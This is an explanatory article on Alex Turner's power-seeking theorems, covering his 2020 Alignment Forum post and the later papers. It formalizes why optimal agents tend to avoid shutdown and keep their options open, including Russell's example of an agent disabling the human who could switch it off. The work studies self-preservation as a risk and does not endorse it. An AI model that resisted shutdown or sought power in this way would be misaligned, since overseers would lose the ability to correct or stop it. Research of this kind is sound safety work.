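# Alex Turner's "Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems"

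## What had Turner proved before the July 2020 post?

*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* is a post that Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, published in July 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI systems safe. It belongs to a line of mathematical work on how large a share of an agent's possible goals make it optimal to gain power or avoid shutdown. Turner first addressed this question in a paper then titled "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power", which he renamed in December 2020 to the better-known "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power". His results covered only agents that weigh the far future as heavily as the present. In the post, he set out to extend them to agents that discount the future, using a symmetry argument, and to list which of the paper's other simplifying assumptions could be dropped.

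### The claim in dispute

The informal idea is older than the mathematics. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted those tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Survival is one such aim, even for an agent that doesn't value survival for its own sake, because an agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading, since filing a tax return is also useful for most human goals and nobody speaks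 of a drive to do it.

In September 2019 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador rejected the worry in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence helped individuals among our primate ancestors to dominate others, so people now conflate intelligence with dominance. AI systems, they argued, never went through natural selection and have no survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the online exchange *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy problem in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has some small chance of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no emotions or instincts. LeCun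 answered that no sane designer would leave safeguards out of the objective. Zador doubted that attacking humans would often be the best plan, because they might retaliate.

Russell's example is correct, but it is one reward function in one environment that he built for the purpose. It shows that self-protection can be optimal for an agent with no instinct for it. Zador questioned how common such cases are, and answering him requires counting how many goals make self-protection optimal.

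Turner came to the counting problem through earlier work on side effects. He told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2021), that he had designed a penalty to stop agents from causing them. It discouraged an agent from changing its ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals. In a small test environment, the penalty kept the agent from pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, even though none of the random goals were about boxes. Turner did not know why it worked. He began working through small environments by hand, and came to think that the explanation would also bear on instrumental convergence.

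### The model and its terms

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. For example, a robot at its charging dock can switch itself off or move into a hall, and from the hall it can enter the kitchen or the garage. This MDP has five states (dock, off, hall, kitchen, garage), and it is deterministic because each action has only one possible result. Off, kitchen and garage are terminal states, which means that once the robot enters one, it stays there and collects that state's reward again at every later step.

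A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents a goal the agent might have. Suppose it gives 0.6 to off, 0.2 to the hall, 0.9 to the kitchen, 0.1 to the garage and 0 to the dock. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "go to the hall, then to the kitchen". The discount rate, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts, and an optimal policy earns the most total discounted reward. At γ = 0.5, switching off earns 0.6 and going to the kitchen earns 0.55, so switching off is optimal. At γ = 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 7.47, so going to the kitchen is optimal. The optimal policy changes at γ = 4/7, even though the reward function stays the same.

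Turner formalizes an option as a visit distribution, the discounted count of how often a policy visits each state from a given start. For the kitchen trip at γ = 0.5, the dock counts for 1, the hall for 0.5, and the kitchen for 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Multiplying each count by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value, 0.55. The robot has three visit distributions from the dock, one for each terminal state. In other environments some visit distributions are redundant, and the theorems leave them out. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two rooms, pacing between them never earns more than staying in the better one.

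The theory treats the reward function as random. Under IID (independent and identically distributed) reward, each state's reward is a separate draw from the same distribution, for instance a random number between 0 and 1 for each of the robot's five states, so no state has an advantage before the draw. The optimality probability of an action is the chance that the action is optimal for the drawn reward function. With uniform rewards, leaving the dock has an optimality probability of (3 + γ)/6. When γ is close to 0, this is about one half, because only the next state matters and the hall and off states are equally likely to have the higher reward. When γ is close to 1, it is about two thirds. In these theorems, instrumental convergence means only that one action has a higher optimality probability than another.

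### Power as average attainable value

Turner took power to be the ability to achieve a range of different things. On AXRP he offered a piece of linguistic evidence: the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". His measure, written POWER to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × (average optimal value at s − mean reward).

The average optimal value at a state s is the total reward the best policy collects from s onward, averaged over the random reward functions. It includes the reward of s, which the agent collects whatever it does next, so the formula subtracts the mean reward. The later steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front divides by that weight to give an average per step.

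Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and an agent is one step away from n terminal states. For each reward function it goes to the best of them, and the highest of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 when the agent has no choice, 2/3 with two terminal states and 10/11 with ten. In the robot example, the off state has a POWER of 1/2 and the hall has 2/3. The dock's POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4 as γ goes from 0 to 1, because a short-sighted robot there is in effect choosing between two next states and a farsighted one among three final states.

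Several facts follow from the definition. A state with only one possible future has the lowest possible POWER, equal to the mean reward. Forced moves before the next choice pull POWER down toward that minimum. In the limit as γ approaches 1, no move can raise POWER, and a move lowers it if it makes any final state or repeating loop of states unreachable.

Optimal policies sometimes pass up states with higher POWER. Turner at first read his results as showing that optimal policies go where POWER is highest, but in a follow-up under his forum name, TurnTrout, he acknowledged that Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a subtle problem with that interpretation. Suppose an agent can enter a lobby, where it may stay or move on to a corridor, or it can go directly to the corridor, which leads to two terminal rooms. For a very farsighted agent with uniform rewards, the lobby has a POWER of 3/4 and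 the corridor 2/3. Yet going straight to the corridor is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the lobby is a detour whenever one of the two rooms is the best place to end up. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of a person who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. An upgrade that added the last place would increase that person's power, but getting it would be a waste of time for most destinations.

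### The June 2020 theorem

The June 2020 version of the paper therefore bases its main result on a count of final states, in Lemma 18 and Theorem 19. As γ approaches 1, the rewards an agent collects on the way become negligible compared with the reward it keeps collecting at the end, so an optimal policy heads for whichever final situation gives the most reward. If every option worth considering ends with the agent staying in a single state, the optimal policy ends in the highest-reward state that the agent can reach and stay in. Because reward is IID, each of those states has the same chance of being the highest. Ties have probability zero because the reward distribution is continuous.

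So if there are N such states, each is the best one with probability 1/N, and the optimality probability of any set of them is its share of the total (Lemma 18). By Theorem 19, if one set has more than K times as many of these states as another, ending up in the first set is more than K times as likely to be optimal. For the robot, leaving the dock gives access to two of the three final states and has an optimality probability of 2/3 in the limit, which agrees with the formula above. These fractions don't depend on the shape of the reward distribution, so they are the same for uniform and heavily lopsided rewards.

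Turner applied the result to a well-known grid from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. An agent moves around eleven squares, with a reward at one of them, and its optimal policy avoids one square that the agent could never leave. Avoiding this square might be called instrumentally convergent, but a sceptic could call that claim subjective, since some reward functions make the square the best destination. The theorem makes the claim precise by giving the proportion of reward functions for which avoiding the square is optimal. If the agent can stay in any of the eleven squares, a farsighted optimal policy enters the trap only when the trap has the highest reward. This happens for 1/11 of reward functions, and optimal policies for the other 10/11 avoid it. With a hundred places to stay, the share that avoid it would be 99/100.

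If the trap stands for shutdown, the example is Turner's answer to the 2019 debate. As *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* recounts, the fraction stays the same even if the agent will end up in the trap unless it takes preventive action, however complicated that action is. This holds in the limit because an agent that gives no special weight to the near future loses nothing by taking a thousand steps to avoid the trap. The result does not assume a survival instinct, so it refutes LeCun and Zador's charge within the model. It does not address LeCun's other reply, that designers will put safeguards into the objective, because the theorem counts random reward functions and designers do not choose at random. Turner did not assume that they would. He was concerned that if most reward functions make it optimal to seek power, a designer needs a specific reason to believe that a given one does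 not. He suspected that ordinary objectives, such as cleaning rooms or making coffee, make seeking power optimal, since a deactivated agent earns no reward from them, but he left that for later work.

The 10/11 also depends on how the modeller defines the states. Shutdown gets a small share because it is one state among many. Filan raised this point on AXRP, using Pac-Man as an example. If the final screen shows the score or the board, staying alive gives access to many different final screens, and most reward functions favour it. If every game ends on the same blank "game over" screen, there is one final state however long the agent survives, and Turner agreed that agents with no discounting would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. Filan took this as a sign that undiscounted agents are a poor model of how a smart agent would behave. Turner agreed, and said that in such a case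 one should look at agents that care a good deal about the future but don't weigh all of it equally.

Pac-Man raises a second complication, because the agent can also circle the maze forever. The reward from a loop is an average over several states, and the chance that this average beats a single state's reward depends on the distribution. The paper resolves part of this problem. If survival is more likely than death to be best when counting only the single states where a surviving agent could stay, then it is still more likely when loops are included, because loops add ways for survival to be best and none for death.

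### What the results assumed

*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* lists the original assumptions. The agent is optimal, which learned policies rarely are. The environment is finite and deterministic, and the agent observes all of it at every step. It is also Markovian, meaning that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Reward is IID across states and drawn from a bounded, continuous distribution, and the agent is infinitely farsighted.

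Turner's results depend heavily on the IID condition. Without some such restriction, one could choose a distribution that always gives the off state the highest reward, and switching off would then be optimal for the robot with probability 1. A sufficiently tailored distribution can make almost any action look convergent. IID reward rules this out by treating all states alike, but it describes hardly any realistic task, because in realistic tasks some states are more likely than others to be worth something.

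The paper established which action is favoured only in the limits as the discount rate γ approaches 0 or 1. As γ approaches 1, the number of final states each action can lead to determines which is favoured. As γ approaches 0, every state one step away is equally likely to be the best, so there is no instrumental convergence. For values in between, the paper proved that instrumental convergence exists exactly when some option's optimality probability changes with γ, but this test doesn't show which action is favoured.

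A two-branch environment shows why intermediate values of γ are harder to handle. One branch leads straight to a terminal state, and the other passes through one state before reaching a different terminal state. As γ approaches 0 or 1, each branch is optimal with probability approaching one half, whatever continuous distribution the rewards come from. At γ = 0.5, the probability is still one half if rewards are uniform. But if high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x², the longer branch is optimal with probability 17/36, slightly less than half. Its return is the average of two draws, which is very high less often than a single draw is.

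## How does the post extend the theorems to agents that discount the future?

When γ is between 0 and 1, every state along a route affects whether the route is optimal, with a weight that depends on γ. As γ rises, the agent's preference between two routes can reverse more than once. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* that, for any fixed reward function, the ranking of two visit distributions can reverse at most 2|S| − 2 times, where |S| is the number of states.

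The direct way to find an optimality probability is to measure the set of reward functions for which a route beats all its rivals. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* gives an example of the inequality this involves:

r₁ + γr₂/(1 − γ) > max( r₃ + γ(r₄ + γr₅)/(1 − γ²), r₃ + γr₅/(1 − γ), r₃/(1 − γ) )

On the left, the agent collects r₁ once and then r₂ forever. On the right, it starts with r₃ and then alternates between r₄ and r₅, settles on r₅, or stays at r₃. If rewards are uniformly distributed, the probability is the volume of the region of a five-dimensional cube where the inequality holds, and the region's boundaries move whenever γ changes. Smith wrote software to calculate such inequalities, but this environment is tiny, and the number of routes to compare grows quickly with the number of states.

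### Finding one action's options inside another's

Turner gets around the problem by comparing how likely two actions are without calculating either probability. In the post's example, a robot called Frank can start with red, blue or green gems. The red gems lead into a small network of states that includes a dragon's castle, and the blue gems lead into a larger one that includes a heap of gold. Reward is IID, so the gold is no more likely than the castle to have a high reward. The earlier theorems implied only that Frank is equally likely to pick red, blue or green gems at γ = 0, and equally likely to end up in each terminal state at γ = 1.

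Part of the blue network has the same layout as the whole red network, so relabeling the states can turn every red route into a blue route of the same shape without changing Frank's starting position. The blue options therefore contain a copy of the red options, plus some others. Turner concluded that blue is strictly more likely to be optimal than red for every γ between 0 and 1, and that most agents don't choose red. Adding the green gems makes red even less likely.

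Turner uses "most agents" as shorthand for a large share of the possible reward functions. Turner clarified this when a commenter asked about agents with different time horizons, explaining that there is only ever one agent in the environment.

Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the paper, restated the argument for his newsletter on alignment research. Suppose action A leads to a part of the environment with graph G1, action B leads to a part with graph G2, and some subgraph of G2 is isomorphic to G1, meaning it has the same pattern of arrows under different labels. The agent then has all the choices after B that it would have after A, so B is at least as likely to be optimal. Shah thought this matched the usual intuition that an agent that collects resources can do everything it could have done without them, and more. He described the post's criteria as sufficient but not necessary.

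### A worked example

The smallest interesting case has one red option and two blue ones. Red leads to a terminal state r. Blue leads to a state b1, where the agent can stay forever or move on to a terminal state b2. Here r, b1 and b2 also denote the states' rewards, and each route's value is its discounted average reward per step, counting from the first step after the choice. Red is worth r. Blue is worth b1 if the agent stays, and (1 − γ)b1 + γb2 if it moves on at once. The better of the two blue values equals b1 plus γ times the amount, if any, by which b2 exceeds b1.

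With uniform rewards, b1 averages 1/2, and b2 exceeds b1 by 1/6 on average, counting the excess as zero when b2 is lower. Blue's average value is therefore 1/2 + γ/6. A uniform r falls below any given number between 0 and 1 with probability equal to that number, so blue is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6 and red with probability 1/2 − γ/6. At γ = 1/2, these are 7/12 and 5/12.

The swap argument shows without this arithmetic that blue is optimal more often than red. At γ = 1/2, let r = 0.8, b1 = 0.3 and b2 = 0.9. Staying at b1 is worth 0.3 and moving on is worth 0.6, so red is optimal. If we swap the rewards of r and b1 and keep b2 the same, red is worth 0.3 and staying at b1 is worth 0.8, so blue is optimal.

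The same thing happens in every case where red is optimal. Red is optimal only if r is at least b1, since otherwise the agent would do better to go to b1 and stay there. After the exchange, b1 is at least r, so blue is optimal. Exchanging the rewards a second time restores the original reward function, so two different red cases never turn into the same blue case. Because reward is IID, a set of reward functions has the same probability before and after the exchange. The blue cases are therefore together at least as probable as the red ones.

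Some blue cases have no red partner. Suppose γ = 1/2, r = 0.6, b1 = 0.5 and b2 = 0.9. Moving on to b2 is worth 0.7, so blue is optimal. After r and b1 are exchanged, moving on is worth 0.75 and red is worth 0.5, so blue is still optimal. At this discount rate, such cases have a total probability of 1/6, which is the gap between blue's probability of being optimal (7/12) and red's (5/12).

The swap doesn't require uniform rewards. Suppose high rewards are more common, so that the chance of a reward below x is x². Red's probability at γ = 1/2 then rises from 5/12 (about 42%) to 31/72 (about 43%). The exact probability depends on the distribution, but it stays below one half for any continuous IID distribution whenever γ is above 0. This is because there is always some chance that r and b1 are close together and b2 is well above both, and blue is then the better choice whichever of r and b1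 is higher.

### When waiting costs a step

A copy has to begin at the same distance from the agent as the original. In another of Turner's examples, which has the same layout as the robot at its charging dock, an agent can either take candy and keep it, or wait one step and then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug. It can't stay in the waiting state. With uniform rewards, candy is therefore optimal with probability (3 − γ)/6, the same probability as for red.

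Yet when γ is between 0 and 1, the waiting side contains no copy of the candy option. Frank gets to candy in one step and to chocolate in two, and the post requires the relabelling to leave Frank where he is, so a state one step from him must correspond to another state one step from him. Without that requirement, a literal reading of Shah's summary would count chocolate as an isomorphic subgraph, because on its own it is a terminal state just as candy is.

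The following calculation shows that the requirement matters. Suppose half of all rewards fall in a very narrow band just below 1, and the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Take γ to be small, but still large compared with the width of the band. If only one of candy and wait has a reward in the band, that one is nearly always the better choice, and it is equally likely to be either. If neither reward is in the band, each choice is better about half the time. If both are, their rewards are almost equal, so the later rewards determine which choice is better. In a quarter of these cases, chocolate and hug both lie outside the band, and candy is better. In the rest, each choice is again better about half the time. Candy is therefore better in about 5/8 of the cases where candy and wait are both in the band, and in about 17/32 of all cases.

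When γ isn't tiny, the probability that candy is optimal approaches (17 − 3γ)/32 as the band narrows. This is above one half for γ below 1/3. At γ = 0.1, candy is optimal for 52.2% of reward functions. In the red and blue example, with the same distribution and discount rate, red is optimal for 49.0%. The results differ because an agent at b1 can stay there if b2 turns out to be poor, whereas an agent that waits for chocolate or a hug has to accept one of them.

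So two environments can have identical curves under uniform reward, yet the action favoured under uniform reward may be favoured for all IID distributions in only one of them. The candy game also supports Shah's remark that the criteria aren't necessary, since waiting is more likely to be optimal under uniform reward at every γ above 0 even though there is no copy to explain it.

The post connects the symmetry argument to a familiar argument about shutdown. A goal might favour shutting down at once, but an agent that stays active could still shut down later, and it has many other states available too. In the simplest case this argument holds even though shutting down later takes longer, which was the problem in the candy game. Suppose the agent can switch off now, or go to an active state a and switch off one step later, ending in the same off state. Postponing replaces one step of being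 off with one step of being active, so its value is (1 − γ)a + γ × off. Switching off now can therefore be optimal only if the reward of off is at least that of a, which has a probability of one half under any continuous IID reward distribution.

The guarantee can fail if the agent has to pass through two active states before it can next switch off. The off state's reward is then compared with a weighted average of two rewards, which favors the off state when high rewards are common, as in the earlier two-branch environment. Other attractive options could still favor staying active, but the symmetry no longer guarantees this.

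### Third actions and repeated copies

Exchanging rewards can also affect actions outside the comparison. Suppose red leads to a terminal state r and blue to a terminal state b, so the two actions' options are exact copies. If these are the only actions, each is optimal half the time. Now add a green action, which leads to a state g and from there to b. At γ = 1/2 with uniform rewards, red is optimal with probability 5/12, blue with 1/3 and green with 1/4. Green displaces blue more often than red because a high reward at b also raises the value of the green route. In the formal theorem that replaced the post's sketch, Turner and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the agent can reach the matched states only through the two actions being compared.

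The post also makes the stronger claim that if the symmetry occurs twice, the agent is at least twice as likely to do the instrumentally convergent thing. This is correct if the two copies are separate. Suppose blue and green each contain their own copy of red's options, and none of the three shares states with the others. Then blue and green are each at least as likely as red, so the agent is at least twice as likely to avoid red as to choose it.

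The doubling claim is not correct in general when both copies lie behind one action. Suppose red leads through one state to a single terminal state, and blue leads through one state to a choice of two. Blue contains two copies of the red route, but they share their first state. With uniform rewards, blue is optimal with probability 37/60 at γ = 1/2 and red with probability 23/60, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio reaches 2 only in the limit as γ approaches 1, where the shared first state stops mattering. It falls to 1 as γ approaches 0, as it must given the post's conclusion that there is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0 in a deterministic environment. Turner and colleagues also use γ = 1 in an example of doubling in the paper.

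### The post's conclusions and its list of assumptions

Turner ended with three conclusions, all for IID reward:

- At γ = 0, deterministic environments have no instrumental convergence.
- For γ between 0 and 1, optimal policies are strictly more likely to head for parts of the future that offer strictly more options, in the sense of containing a copy and something extra. These parts also give the agent strictly more power.
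- At γ = 1, it is instrumentally convergent to gain access to a wide range of terminal states.

The first conclusion's restriction to deterministic environments is necessary. If one action leads to state x, another to state y, and a third to x or y on a coin toss, even an agent that looks only one step ahead will never strictly prefer the third action, because the average of two rewards can't exceed the higher one. The first two actions are each optimal half the time and the third almost never.

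The worked example illustrates the second conclusion's claim about power. With uniform rewards, r has a POWER of 1/2 and b1 has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. Turner regarded the third conclusion as a special case of having strictly more options, except that the paths to the terminal states no longer have to match. Candy and chocolate therefore count as equivalent only at γ = 1.

The post also goes through the assumptions behind the original theorems and notes which of them Turner could now drop.

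| Assumption | Status in the post |
|---|---|
| The agent is infinitely farsighted | Relaxed, by the copy argument |
| The environment is deterministic | Relaxed; Turner had already extended the paper to random transitions |
| The next state depends only on the present state and action | Relaxed for environments with a fixed length of memory |
| Reward is IID, bounded and continuous | Not relaxed; Turner withdrew his sketches for non-IID reward |
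| The agent is optimal | Not relaxed |
| The environment is finite and fully observable | Not relaxed |

By redefining the states, the post relaxes the assumption that the environment has no memory. Suppose a door opens only if the agent pressed a button one step earlier. What happens next then depends on the agent's last two positions. If each pair of successive positions counts as one state, the environment satisfies the assumption, and the theorems apply. The same method works for any fixed number of remembered steps.

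However, this changes what a random goal is. A room entered from the hall and the same room entered from the garden are now two states, and under IID reward they have independent rewards. The goals the theorems count can then depend on the agent's route as well as its position. To count only goals that depend on the present position, one has to give the paired states the same reward, and reward over the new states is then no longer IID.

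The post's theorems still assume full observability and an agent that knows exactly how the environment works. They therefore don't cover uncertainty, which one commenter suggested might itself be a reason to gain power. Even an agent with one fixed goal copes better with unforeseen circumstances if it has more money.

Turner tried to relax the IID assumption and then restored it. The first version of the post contained proof sketches for other reward distributions, but he later removed them because he thought the actual theorems looked different from what he had expected. Relaxing the assumption is difficult because the swap requires that exchanging two states' rewards leave the distribution unchanged. A distribution tailored to favour r fails this requirement, and can make red optimal every time even though blue contains a copy of red. Independence matters less, since positively correlated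 rewards cause no trouble in the worked example as long as the distribution treats r and b1 alike.

Turner also removed the proof sketches for IID reward because the full proofs had turned out to be much more involved than he expected. He referred readers to the paper for the full proofs.

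## Which of the post's claims survived into the published papers?

Turner's promised proofs appeared in December 2020, in the sixth public version of the paper. Theorem 6.6 proves the post's central claim, that with IID reward an action with strictly more options is strictly more likely to be optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. It adds a bottleneck condition, that the agent can reach the matched states only through the two actions being compared. This is the restriction that ruled out the green route. Theorem 6.9 covers γ = 1.

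The post described the extension to random transitions as already done, but the December version was the first public one to include it. In a random environment, a copy has to match the probabilities as well as the pattern of arrows. For example, an action with a 60:40 chance of leading to two states doesn't contain a copy of an action with a 50:50 chance of leading to two others. Turner and colleagues note that such irregular randomness can make their symmetry conditions hard to meet.

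The December version still assumed IID reward, and its authors wrote that they could prove little without it.

The post cites Theorem F.5 for its proofs, but F.5 in the December 2020 version of the paper is an unrelated lemma. The final version has its proofs in Appendix E, and the corresponding result is Proposition 6.9.

### More power, but less likely to be optimal

The action leading to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal, as the lobby and corridor example showed. Theorem 6.2 of the December version proves this with a different counterexample, which uses a discount rate of 0.12 and a reward distribution in which the chance of a reward below x is x². The paper gives a probability of 0.91 that the action leading to less POWER is optimal.

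That figure is too high for any choice between two different next states in a deterministic environment. At γ = 0.12, the next state's reward makes up 88% of a route's average value, and both next states' rewards come from the same distribution. Even if every later reward were 1 after one state and 0 after the other, going to the first state would be optimal with a probability of only about 0.66.

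The theorem's conclusion is still correct, though the margin can be very small. Suppose going up leads to a terminal state, while going right leads through two states that offer no choice and then to a choice between two terminal states. With the same distribution and discount rate, going right leads to a POWER of 0.683 and going up to 0.667, but going up is optimal with probability 0.509. As in the earlier two-branch environment, this distribution favours the shorter route, and at this discount rate the choice on the right comes too late to make up for that. If we remove one of the two states that offer no choice, the probability for going up falls to 0.491, so going up is no longer more likely to be optimal.

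The final version of the paper uses the lobby and corridor example instead, so the result no longer depends on a narrow margin.

### Orbits replace IID reward

Turner tried on and off for half a year to remove the IID assumption. In May 2021 he was still rewriting the paper and discussing it with a reader, who wrote *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*. The seventh version, from June 2021, dropped the assumption. It relabels states in the same way as the post, but applies the relabelling to one reward function at a time.

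A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by rearranging its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that blue is at least as good as red "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make blue strictly better than red as make red strictly better than blue. They compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. This way of counting later drew objections.

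The simplest orbit puts one unit of reward in a single state and nothing anywhere else. The red and blue example has four states: the start, red's r, and blue's b1 and b2. For any γ between 0 and 1, the votes are:

| State with the unit of reward | Better action |
|---|---|
| r | Red |
| b1 | Blue, staying at b1 |
| b2 | Blue, moving on to b2 |
| Start | Neither, since the agent leaves the start either way |

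Blue wins by two votes to one. No probability distribution over goals went into this count.

The general proof exchanges r and b1 as before, which turns each red vote into a blue vote. Both votes belong to the same orbit, because the exchange only rearranges rewards. No two red votes become the same blue vote (the mapping is an injection), so the orbit has at least as many votes for blue as for red.

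However, blue can tie with the other action. Suppose the four rewards are 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and γ = 1/2. Of the 24 ways to assign them to the four states, 12 favour each action. Above γ = 8/9, 16 favour blue and 8 favour the other action, because an agent that cares more about the future loses less by passing through a low-reward b1 on its way to a high-reward b2.

The word "strictly" in the post's claim means something slightly different in the orbit version. Under IID reward, blue was strictly more likely to be optimal for every continuous distribution. In the orbit version, at least as many members of every orbit favor blue as favor the alternative, and in at least one orbit more members favor blue.

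Distributions over reward functions have orbits too. Suppose someone is fairly sure that the agent's designers will reward r. Rearranging which states get which rewards produces other beliefs, including one just as confident about b1. At least as many beliefs in this orbit make blue the more likely action as make red the more likely one. An IID distribution stays the same however the states are rearranged, so its orbit has only one member. The new theorem therefore rules out that member making red more likely, which gives the earlier inequality for IID reward.

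This also removes the problem of the tailored distribution. One can still choose a distribution that always makes switching off optimal, but the theorem matches it with a rearranged one that favours staying active. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two better describes a real designer.

### What the final version proves

The paper appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in December 2021. Proposition 6.9 of the final version follows the post's argument most closely, with one part about optimality and another about POWER.

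For optimality, the proposition requires a copy and the bottleneck condition. When both hold, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If the extra options include one that is uniquely best for some reward function, the same is not true of the action with fewer options at any γ strictly between 0 and 1. This strict result does not cover γ = 0, which fits the post's first conclusion.

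The result for POWER doesn't need the bottleneck condition, only that the agent can't return to its starting state after taking the action with fewer options. But the post's claim that the parts of the future with more options give the agent strictly more power had to be weakened to a claim about most reward distributions, because POWER is an average over a distribution. For example, if all the reward is always in the off state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even though the agent can do nothing there.

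The "for most" result is also limited to comparing states in pairs, as Turner and colleagues point out. Suppose most members of an orbit give state B more POWER than state A, and most give state C more than B. There may still be no majority that gives both rankings, because the two majorities can be made up of different members.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies Proposition 6.9 to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options that the robot can't get back, so the result suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. This example is close to the side-effects problem that first led Turner to the subject. The result doesn't cover whether the robot breaks the vase later, once doing so serves its goal.

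Proposition 6.9 requires a symmetry that is hard to find in realistic environments, because whole routes have to match step for step. Theorem 6.13 requires less because it compares only where agents end up. It applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, and it uses recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. For example, an agent that paces between two rooms spends half its time in each.

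If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, average-reward agents end up in the larger set for most reward functions. The theorem also requires that the remaining outcomes worth considering share no states with either set. The candy game now qualifies even though waiting takes an extra step, because the agent can stay forever at candy, chocolate or the hug.

Avoiding shutdown is a special case. If an agent can stay permanently in any of at least three states, for most reward functions it will not settle in any given one. It may still pass through that state, as a robot can cross the middle of a room without stopping there. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so if it is going to end up elsewhere, it must avoid that state altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-reward policies in Pac-Man tend to avoid dying immediately, for most ways of assigning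 reward to the game's states. They assume that the "game over" state displays the final configuration of the board, which puts this example on the favourable side of Filan's distinction.

Theorem 6.13 determines the agent's first move when the agent is at a fork whose two branches have no outcomes in common. If one branch's outcomes contain a copy of the other's, taking that branch tends to be optimal and to give the agent more POWER. In other situations, the theorem doesn't always determine the first move, since a place with more outcomes can be a detour.

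### Why average reward is different from a discount rate near 1

The abstract of the June 2021 version said the result about larger sets of terminal states held when the discount rate is sufficiently close to 1. The final abstract restricts it to agents that maximize average reward. The difference matters a good deal when the theorem has to cover every individual reward function, but hardly matters with continuous IID reward, because two terminal states then almost never have exactly the same reward.

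Suppose an agent can walk down a corridor of three states to a single terminal state, or step directly into either of two other terminal states. Each of seven reward functions puts one unit of reward in a different state, including the start. A discounting agent takes the corridor if the reward is in any of its three states or at its far end, even when γ is 0.999, because collecting a reward once is better than never collecting one. The agent therefore prefers the corridor under four of the reward functions and a direct step under two, although the corridor leads to fewer terminal states.

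An agent that maximizes average reward ignores any reward it collects only once. If the reward is in the corridor, every route has a long-run average of zero, so all routes are tied. Only rewards in terminal states can make one route better than another, and the corridor is the worse route in two of those cases for every one in which it is better.

Turner and colleagues leave connecting average-reward optimality with optimality at discount rates near 1 to future work, but they prove that POWER changes continuously with γ. So if an action leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1, though this doesn't establish that the action is optimal. They also suggest, but don't prove, the broader claim that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

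The post's third conclusion survived for agents that don't discount. Its second conclusion, which covers agents with ordinary discount rates, requires the stricter kind of symmetry.

### The claim about repeated symmetries

The 2021 paper left open how far the post's doubling claim holds in general, and in particular whether an environment with a million suitable relabellings must have a stronger tendency than an environment with only one.

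In the candy game with average reward, each reward function that makes candy the unique best outcome can be turned into two for which waiting is optimal. Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes chocolate the unique best outcome, and swapping those of candy and the hug does the same for the hug. The two new reward functions always differ because they have different best outcomes.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, his co-author at Oregon State, proved a general version in 2022. If one set of outcomes contains 500 separate copies of another, at least 500 times as many members of each orbit favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The doubling claim therefore holds for choices among final outcomes, but the result doesn't establish it for discounted routes that share a first state.

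### Dropping the assumption of optimality

In late 2021, Turner argued that these results had always depended on there being more ways to choose something from a large set of outcomes than from a small one, rather than on optimal choice. The same counting argument applies to an agent that always picks the worst outcome, because swapping two outcomes' utilities redirects it just as reliably as it redirects an agent that picks the best.

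A satisficer is an agent that accepts anything good enough. Suppose one is offered a cherry, an apple and a banana, and picks at random among the fruits whose utility reaches some threshold. The utilities are 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned to the fruits in six ways.

With a threshold of 7, only the fruit worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer acts exactly as an optimal agent would, taking the cherry in two of the six arrangements and one of the other fruits in four. With a threshold of 3, two fruits are acceptable. In the four arrangements where the cherry is one of them, the satisficer is equally likely to take it or the other acceptable fruit. In the remaining two, it never takes the cherry. At this threshold, then, the cherry is not the more likely choice in any arrangement.

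The property behind this is retargetability, the basis of Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 paper, also published at NeurIPS. A decision procedure takes some input, such as a utility function, and gives a probability of choosing from each set of outcomes. In the simplest version of their definition, the procedure is retargetable from set A to set B if a single rearrangement turns every input that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. The injection from the orbit argument then works as before, so at least as many inputs in each orbit favour B as favour A.

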